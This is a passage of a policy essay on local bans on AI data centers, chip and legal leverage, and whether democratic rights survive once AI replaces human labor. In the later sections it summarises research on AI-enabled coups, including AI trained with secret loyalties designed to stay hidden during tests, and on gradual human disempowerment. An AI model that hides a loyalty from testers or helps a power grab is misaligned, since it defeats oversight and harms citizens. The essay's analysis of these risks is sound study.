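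Voters have been even more hostile than councils. In June, Monterey Park, California, voted 86 percent to 14 to ban data centers, including at least one that was nearly ready to build (CP&DR, *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*, 2026). Most of the year's local measures went to voters in the midterm elections on 3 November. By the next day, communities had decided 47, and in 46 of them voters either adopted a restriction or rejected a proposal that would have encouraged building (Greenwood, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, 2026). Supporters of data centers won only in North Dakota (Whalen, *Voters across the country reject data centers*, 2026). In Ohio, 21 municipalities turned to ballot measures or referendums, and voters opposed projects for Amazon and Meta, among others (Law360, *Ohio Voters Limit Data Centers In Ballot Question Test*).

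The 46-to-1 score overstates what the votes can do. Some measures were outright bans or required voters to approve each project, but others only advised local officials. Measures also reach the ballot mostly where opponents are organized. Still, a UMass Amherst poll suggests that hostility is widespread, with 11 percent of Americans saying they would support an AI data center in their community.

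Getting a measure on the ballot can be hard. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes several failures in the spring. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on tax breaks for a data center. According to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026), business groups in another city sued over a referendum, and a judge let it go ahead but warned that a court might later invalidate the result.

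### How much the moratoriums have stopped

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data center industries, checked local data center moratoriums against a list of projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* gives the firm's October 2026 results. More than 300 local moratoriums covered areas with about 21 gigawatts of projects, but only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. The firm expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027. These figures exclude a freeze on permits in Texas.

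The firm's analyst Maya Barkin found that moratoriums tend to miss a project's site, permit or timeline. Some miss the site because they cover places where nobody plans to build. Boise, Idaho, banned "mega data centers" a week after the midterms but had no applications for one. Superior, Wisconsin, acted after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota, where Superior has no authority.

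A moratorium does not stop a project that already has the approval officials have stopped issuing, or that never needed it. New York's order exempts any developer that filed a complete application in time. A pause that ends before the developer needs the approval does not delay the project either. Marshalltown, Iowa, paused applications for four months, and the Memphis council adopted a 135-day moratorium after a 6–6 tie on an 18-month one. By then, Elon Musk's company xAI had already built its first data center in Memphis, in 2024. Construction took 122 days, less time than the pause lasts.

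The audit's reassuring result is open to doubt. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts and has a reputation to protect, though its method is fairly thorough. SemiAnalysis says its *Datacenter Industry Model* follows more than 5,000 facilities through permits, property records and satellite images. The investor Brad Gerstner expects only about 25 gigawatts to be built in 2027, while SemiAnalysis forecasts 43. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) respond in *Datacenters 2027* that more than 24 gigawatts are already in an advanced stage of construction at just 40 sites.

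In September, newspapers reported that local opposition had disrupted $68 billion of new projects, which may not represent much more capacity than 2.3 gigawatts. At the price of the Genesee County data center, which was planned for about 500 megawatts, $68 billion would buy about 1.75 gigawatts. Many announced prices leave out the chips, though, and at those prices the same sum would cover several times as much capacity.

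The audit also can't count projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition in a county. Those projects never appear as delays. The omission probably matters little for the national total as long as other counties will accept the projects.

The forecast for 2028 is less secure, because most of that year's projects have not broken ground. Texas began auditing its queue for grid connections in August 2026. On 21 September it also froze environmental permits, which stopped developers from avoiding the queue by building their own power plants. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 62 gigawatts in 2028, close to 30 percent of it in Texas (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*). The grid operator aims to file its report on 10 December. If permitting resumes soon afterward, some projects can absorb the delay. If the state waits until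 the legislative session ends in May, the freeze will last about eight months.

One state agency in Texas could therefore do more to slow the industry than 300 towns. A statewide freeze also covers the sites in Texas that developers would otherwise move to, and Barkin and colleagues call a long freeze the biggest risk to their forecast. Texas officials have other reasons to want growth, so they may well prefer to reopen on stricter terms.

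### What a town can get

Like an employer facing a strike, a developer will concede no more than it would cost to wait or build elsewhere. That cost is close to zero before the developer has bought land, and very large once it has a site, a power contract and a customer expecting delivery. A ban adopted before anyone applies can keep data centers out, but it wins no concessions because there is no developer to bargain with. Towns that want money or better terms do better to bargain after the developer has made these commitments but still needs the town's approval.

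Saline Township, Michigan, had leverage through its zoning power but could only partly use it. In September 2025 its board refused to rezone farmland for a data center. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued. The township had little money for a long case and settled within weeks. The data center, for OpenAI and Oracle, is going ahead, but the township got about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and community projects, along with limits on water use.

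Conditions elsewhere usually concern power and water too. Barkin and colleagues expect developers to accept most of the conditions politicians are asking for, such as studies of water use and payment for the grid upgrades their projects require. Some developers already offer credits on household electricity bills, and Amazon has stopped requiring local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Arizona has put a three-year pause on new sales tax breaks for data centers. Developers can afford all of this, and the building unions that campaign against moratoriums prefer conditions to a ban.

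These terms almost never deal with AI itself. A council can limit the noise from a data center's generators, but it has no obvious legal basis for asking which model is training inside, and its residents mostly complain about bills, water and farmland. A company can train a model in Texas and serve it to customers in New York. Only a nationwide shortage of computing would affect development, and it would slow careful and careless developers alike.

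### Chips

Developers can move a data center to another county more easily than they can replace their chip suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI models, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print those chips' finest features, and a competitor would probably need many years to match it.

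Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processor chips could replace data centers as the main constraint on AI in 2027 and 2028. That would weaken local moratoriums further, because a developer with more buildings than chips can put its chips in whichever building is ready, and losing one site would affect it little. Chip makers would gain leverage, but they make their money by selling chips, and Nvidia has invested in several of its AI customers, so they are more likely to ask for higher prices than for safer AI.

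Governments have been more willing to refuse. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has kept ASML from shipping its extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls were meant to hold back Chinese developers, and American companies could buy the chips instead. Governments can also trade this leverage away. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

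Controls on chips can nevertheless reach further into AI development than zoning can. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that set security conditions for foreign data centers seeking large numbers of American chips. The rule also restricted exports of unpublished weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, for the most powerful models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

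### Customers, investors and copyright holders

One hospital that refuses an AI system has little effect on the company that makes it, but a government is a large enough customer to make demands, though it may not demand restraint. In February 2026 the US Defense Department told Anthropic to drop contract terms that kept its models from being used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department labeled it a supply-chain risk, which discourages other military contractors from using its models. A federal judge blocked the label in March while the case continued. Other buyers could press for tighter limits in the same way, if enough of them cared and had another supplier.

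Investors have mostly pushed developers to grow. When SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, it kept the right to cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. That put pressure on the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders hold most of the votes, so other shareholders have little say.

Unions' pension funds hold shares, which give workers a kind of leverage that lasts after their jobs have gone. In 2024 the AFL-CIO asked Apple's shareholders to require a report on the company's use of AI. The proposal failed with 37.5 percent of the vote, though directors find it hard to ignore that much support. Such proposals are usually advisory even when they pass.

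Copyright holders have won more money than any of the other groups here. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco found that Anthropic could legally train its models on books it had bought, but not build a permanent library from pirated copies. Facing a trial over the piracy, Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement didn't require Anthropic to withdraw any model, and it gives authors no say over future training on books the company buys.

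How the company got the books determined the size of the payment. If the judge's view of training holds up, an AI company can get around an author's refusal by buying one copy of the book. But the law is unsettled. Another judge in the same court, who ruled for Meta that week, wrote that training on protected books without permission would be illegal in many cases, because it could flood the market with competing work. If a higher court agreed with him, authors and publishers would have a veto over training data, and they would keep it even if AI learned to write.

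### Washington and the states

A higher authority can remove a veto that rests on law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by a vote of 99 to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill and failed.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. It set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states on that list. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on courts and on how much states fear losing the money. In April 2026 the Justice Department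 joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. The next month Colorado's legislature, also under pressure from businesses and the governor, replaced the law with a narrower one.

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress pass a law barring states from regulating AI development but leaving them their zoning powers over data centers. The December order had made much the same exception. The administration was thus prepared to let local governments keep their power to block data centers, while removing state laws that govern the companies' conduct, such as California's law on catastrophic risk.

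That exception may partly reflect how unpopular data centers are, since a member of Congress who voted to override a town's ban would have to defend the vote at home. States can override towns more easily, because towns generally get their zoning powers from the state, and a legislature that wants data centers can take those powers back. Developers may also be able to avoid local rules by building on federal land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centers, including Idaho National Laboratory. The mayor of Boise, in the same state, says mega data centers don't belong anywhere.

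## Whether political rights outlast the value of labor

A town keeps its zoning power only until the state legislature takes it back. Licenses, works councils, copyright and elections have the same weakness, because they give people a veto only while a government honors it. Several writers on AI expect governments to lose their reasons for doing so. Their argument has four steps:

1. Rulers grant rights to people whose cooperation they need.
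2. They have needed people as taxpayers, producers, soldiers and officials.
3. AI can supply what all four provide.
4. So the rights will weaken.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument that political rights may not outlast the value of labor. Citizens influence a government explicitly by voting, and implicitly because the state needs them. A state that needs skilled workers has to build schools, and one that needs soldiers can't treat their families too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

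If AI systems earn most of a country's income, its government can fund itself by taxing a few companies and has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy or educated. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares such a government to one funded by oil. Drago and Laine would start to worry when AI's share of government revenue looked like oil's, which is about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Taxes on companies brought in 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022.

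Political rights can weaken without anybody abolishing them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people still vote and hold office, but automated systems make the decisions and nobody still has the expertise to challenge them. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. They also consider a harsher outcome, in which a government that no longer needs its people uses AI to detect and break up every protest.

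If AI made countries with few rights stronger than freer ones, competition could push even a well-meaning government to restrict its own people. Drago and Laine draw on research by MacInnes and colleagues into how weapons changed ancient societies. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Power spread when iron, which was plentiful, made it possible to arm whole armies of ordinary men.

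### Why people got the vote

Rulers have often needed people without giving them any rights, so the argument's first step is too simple. Medieval lords needed peasants, who grew all the food. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* points out that the peasants were poor, illiterate and too scattered to act together. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners. They do nearly all the private-sector work but have no political rights, since an employer can send them home and hire others. Rulers, like employers, make concessions to people who are hard to replace and able to organize.

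*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, offers one explanation of how that pressure produced elections. In their account, elites gave ordinary people the vote because they feared a revolution. Elites could have offered money instead, but the danger of revolt comes and goes, and nobody would have trusted them to keep paying once the danger had passed. Suppose workers could mount a serious revolt in one year out of ten, and a frightened government offered each of them $1,000 in such a year, or $100 a year on average. If the workers thought a revolution would win them $300 a year, the money would not stop them from revolting, but a permanent say over taxes and spending might.

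This account supports the first step but makes the conclusion less certain. If elites extended the vote as a promise that would bind them after the danger had passed, the vote should survive for some time after people stop being dangerous. Acemoglu and Robinson's later work covers the reverse case, in which elites overthrow a democracy because they would lose more to its taxes than to a coup.

Ben Garfinkel's *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) applies their theory to automation. In farming societies, elites owned land, which is easy to seize and divide, so they had much to fear from poor voters. Industrialists had less to fear, because dividing up a car factory ruins it, and they gained from the schools that voters wanted. Once machines do all the work, Garfinkel expects most people to live on welfare payments and a few to live on investments. Voters would then want much more redistribution, while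 owners would no longer gain from educating people. Strikes and resistance to conscription would stop working, and automated police could suppress protests. Owners would therefore have more reason to end democracy and would face less effective resistance if they tried.

There is good evidence that fear of revolt helped bring about voting reform. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that in the British election of 1831, which followed the Captain Swing riots, places near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform. The resulting Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote mainly to middle-class men. Most farm laborers, whose riots had frightened the landowners, did not get the vote until 1884.

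War is another explanation for the expansion of voting rights. Britain removed the property requirement for male voters in 1918, after conscripting millions of men, and lowered the voting age to 19 for those who had served. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. But war service did not always earn the vote. Among women, the 1918 law enfranchised only those over 30, which left out many of the young women who had worked in munitions factories.

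Political parties have also extended the vote to gain an advantage over each other. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed a reform that roughly doubled Britain's electorate, partly to outdo the Liberals, although large demonstrations had also alarmed Parliament. Dawn Teele's *Forging the Franchise* (2018) argues that women won the vote where they had organized and politicians in a close contest expected to gain from their support. Women had been doing essential work for thousands of years, so the value of their labor poorly explains why they won the vote when they did.

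AI threatens these sources of pressure to different degrees. A government with automated police and weapons has little to fear from a riot and no need for conscripts. But two parties in a close election still need votes, and an unemployed person's vote counts as much as an engineer's. Competition between parties can therefore protect people whose labor has no economic value, as long as leaders who lose elections leave office.

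Rich democracies have an encouraging record of survival. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi (1997) found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. But nearly all of these richer countries owed their wealth to the work of a large educated population. An economy run by AI would be richer still without needing that population, and the record doesn't show whether democracy would survive under those conditions.

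Garfinkel puts more weight on the long run. States have existed for about five thousand years, and dictatorship was the norm for all but the last two hundred. Ancient Greek democracy also lasted a couple of centuries and then disappeared. He would bet that democracy will be much rarer in a thousand years, though he accepts that nobody can be confident. One reader objected that he hadn't shown how often two-century trends reverse, and some trends, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted far longer. The odds over a thousand years are also little help in predicting the next twenty.

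### Oil states and pensioners

No state has yet managed without its people's labor. The closest examples are rentier states, which live on income from oil or minerals instead of taxes from their citizens. Many economists and political scientists think a "resource curse" leaves such countries poorer or less free than others.

Drago and Laine begin with the Democratic Republic of Congo. It has minerals worth more than $24 trillion, yet about 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. In *You Will Eat The Bugs*, Woodhouse uses the same country to predict how governments that get their revenue from AI will treat people. But Congo has had decades of war and dictatorship, so we can't tell from its example what effect mineral wealth has by itself.

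Comparisons across many countries are better evidence, but they disagree:

- Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that depended on oil exports were less democratic.
- Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found that they did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely on resources. They concluded that earlier studies had mistaken long-standing differences between countries for an effect of oil.
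- Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did hinder democracy from about the late 1970s, after governments had taken control of the industry from foreign companies.
- Anar Ahmadov (2014) pooled the results of 29 studies and found a negative link that was real but modest, and that varied between regions.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect on political rights depends on who receives the money. In the 1950s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, so governments could not yet use it to govern without relying on their citizens. Most AI profits now also go to private companies. A government that taxes them heavily, or takes the companies over, would be closer to the oil states of the 1980s.

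Norway found oil in 1969 and remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. Its national fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised the Norwegian finance ministry, points out that the country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an inquisitive press. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

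Norway's democracy survived sudden oil wealth, which is good news for democracies that develop AI. But its government still gets about 70 percent of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it needs Norwegians to run the hospitals, the army and the oil fields. Norway therefore doesn't show what happens to a democracy whose government no longer needs its people's taxes or labor.

Oil-rich dictatorships have also differed greatly in how they treat their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *Position: Token Taxes Can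 Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's figures.

Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threat of revolt. A ruler who fears an uprising spends money to prevent it, and Oman's sultan had come to power during a rebellion. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could spot nearly every threat early and put down revolts with cheap drones. Oman's example also suggests that prosperity may not bring political rights, since Omanis got hospitals and schools but no power to remove the sultan.

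Pensioners are a harder case for the argument than Norway. They produce little, pay less tax than workers and don't fight in wars, but few groups have more political weight. Since 2011 Britain has had a "triple lock," which normally raises the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5 percent. Governments of both main parties have kept the policy despite its cost. Older people vote at high rates, and that has been enough to win them money from workers, even though the state needs workers far more.

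Workers accept paying for pensions partly because they have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. If almost everyone lived on payments from the state, the money would come from a few companies and their owners, who would never expect to need such payments. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* suggests that pensioners also do well because the people with jobs and weapons would rather keep the system going than risk chaos. That preference could sustain a democracy through a long transition, but only while some people still have jobs and weapons.

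Voters who live on state payments would be a large majority and could easily outvote the companies. The companies would then have to move their profits abroad, persuade the voters or end elections. The next question is whether anyone could stop them from ending elections.

### Who gives the machines their orders

An oil state still needs people to guard its wells and palace, and those people can refuse orders. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not carried out the order. Yoon denied giving it. Within hours, 190 lawmakers met and voted unanimously to end martial law, and the soldiers withdrew.

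Officials also have the power to refuse. In January 2021 President Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" 11,780 votes, enough to overturn the state's presidential result. Raffensperger refused, and Trump could not quickly bypass him because state law put the secretary of state in charge of certifying the count.

Soldiers can block an order only if many of them refuse together. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing's Tiananmen Square. A military court sent him to prison, other officers took his men into the city, and the army killed at least hundreds of people. The government could replace one general in days, but it could not have replaced the whole army.

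*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove the need for human help in seizing power. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed the help of many soldiers and officials, but a leader with capable AI would need only systems that follow orders. The paper describes three dangers: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with a secret loyalty that its developers trained into it, and a small group with sole access to much stronger AI than everyone else's. The third could let a few people inside a company or ministry plan a coup that the rest of the state couldn't counter.

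Even if AI can do all the work of soldiers and officials, political rights need not weaken as long as nobody has sole command of it. A legislature could split control of automated forces between several bodies, as constitutions already do with armies and budgets. If a court, a legislature and an independent inspector each held a key needed to operate the machines, a president would need the consent of all three to use them against voters. People who produce nothing could still rely on that protection.

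Davidson also doubts that AI would leave everyone powerless. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that if machines did all the work, the income would go to their owners, and governments could tax and redistribute it. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the main countries and AI companies could lose control of AI that does what they want and tells them the truth. He guesses that well-aligned AI, which reliably does what people intend, is about a tenth as likely to leave all humans powerless as the future is to bring either extreme power for a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

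Davidson acknowledges that this reply offers little comfort to everyone else. He agrees that governments may stop serving people whose work has no value, and thinks power will likely go to a small number of owners, executives and officials. Kulveit and colleagues would object that the reply relies too much on the state. If people live on government payments, the government gains economic leverage over them, and they lose the leverage they had from paying taxes.

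Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the predictions of Kulveit and colleagues contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and that they picture a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition." People have historically fought over new technologies and changed how societies used them. Jedlička expects the anticipation of powerful AI to set off such conflicts, possibly before AI itself has done much. His point resembles the Economic Policy Institute's view that political choices hurt American workers more than machines did.

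The votes against data centers in November 2026 are some evidence for Jedlička's objection, since people acted while their own jobs were mostly intact. But they acted through ballots that officials still count. His objection is strongest for the next few years and weaker for a time when a government could ignore the result without needing soldiers or police who might refuse to help. Kulveit and colleagues are not convinced that people would notice the change and act together to stop it, partly because companies would use their growing wealth to shape public opinion and the law.

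### What could replace labor's leverage

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest heavier taxes on AI income, mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI may own, but expect these to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more a rule cuts into profits, the harder companies will try to get around it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind. Other writers have proposed ways to give people a source of power that doesn't depend on their work, but each has a weak point.

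Broad ownership of AI is the most popular of these. If citizens own shares in the companies, they have an income when wages disappear and perhaps a vote at shareholder meetings. But ownership starts out very unequal. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* reports that in Britain, workers in the highest income groups hold the most wealth and gain most when share prices rise. To spread ownership, a government would have to distribute shares and probably forbid people to sell them. Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, and many people sold theirs cheaply to buyers who ended up controlling the companies.

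A public fund avoids that problem but leaves politicians in control of the money. Alaska invests part of its oil income and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year, because the legislature has to approve the dividend annually like any other spending. A dividend that people could live on would need constitutional protection and a government that obeyed the courts.

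Private shares also depend on the courts. Workers whose savings are stolen can still earn wages, but people who live entirely on shares have nothing to fall back on if the state seizes those shares. Ownership can therefore add to people's political power but can't replace it.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal rule that would at least keep humans in the chain of ownership. AI systems would run what the paper calls algorithmic corporations, which could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. Each corporation would need identifiable human owners, so that somebody is answerable when an AI causes harm. The rule would also support Davidson's assumption that AI income goes to people, but it would not spread that income, since one person could own a thousand such companies.

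Drago and Laine prefer to keep people economically useful by building technology that helps them earn a living and compete with large companies. That would preserve the leverage people get from their labor rather than replace it. It works only if a person with AI produces more than AI alone. Otherwise, people would keep their jobs only as long as the law required it, like railroad firemen on diesel trains, which didn't need them.

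A similar law may be worth having for soldiers, police and senior officials, because the reason to keep them is that they can refuse orders. A fireman could sit idle in the cab and still satisfy the Arkansas law, but a soldier who is there to refuse an unlawful order needs to understand what the machine is about to do and be able to stop it. There must also be enough of these soldiers, under separate commanders, that a president can't get around their refusal by replacing one general.

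Military rivalry is the main threat to such a rule, because human approval slows a weapon down. Rivals have sometimes accepted limits anyway. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Keeping people in the domestic police should be easier, since it gives rival countries no battlefield advantage. Governments could still bypass the rule by calling in automated military units, so it would have to cover every force that can operate at home.

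An alternative to keeping people in these jobs is for developers to build AI that refuses unlawful orders, as a good soldier would. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that governments should require this of AI agents, especially agents that do government work. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models already asks them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters.

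A refusal that a developer trains into a model lasts only until someone retrains it. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons shows that a government may reject a supplier's limits. A government could also train its own system without them. Outsiders would need the right to test the models that police and armies use, and to check that the tested model is the one in service. They would also need to look for secret loyalties, which a developer could design to stay hidden during tests.

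It is also unclear who would tell the AI what the law is. South Korea's soldiers had to decide whether the president's order was lawful long before any court ruled on it. An AI that waited for a ruling would let a fast coup succeed, but one that decided for itself could block an elected government's orders. An error could also disable every police unit running the same model at once, whereas soldiers don't all make the same mistake at the same moment. Requiring several independently built systems would reduce the risks of both a single AI's veto and a simultaneous failure, and *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one developer.

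Writers also disagree about when to act. The token tax proposal would charge AI companies for the text their models process, and it is meant to become law before governments lose the incentive to share the money. Woodhouse similarly expects people to turn to the government for help only once it has stopped needing them. Davidson thinks much of the work can wait. He argues that gradual disempowerment would unfold slowly enough for people to understand it and respond, with better AI to help them.

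Governments have good reason to wait on measures that depend on facts nobody has yet, such as the right rate for a tax on AI, but much less reason to wait on rules about force. A rule that only a person may order the police to fire on a crowd would require almost no change today, because people already give those orders. Once a government has bought machines to give them, the same rule would require scrapping the machines, and the officers who might have insisted on it would be gone.
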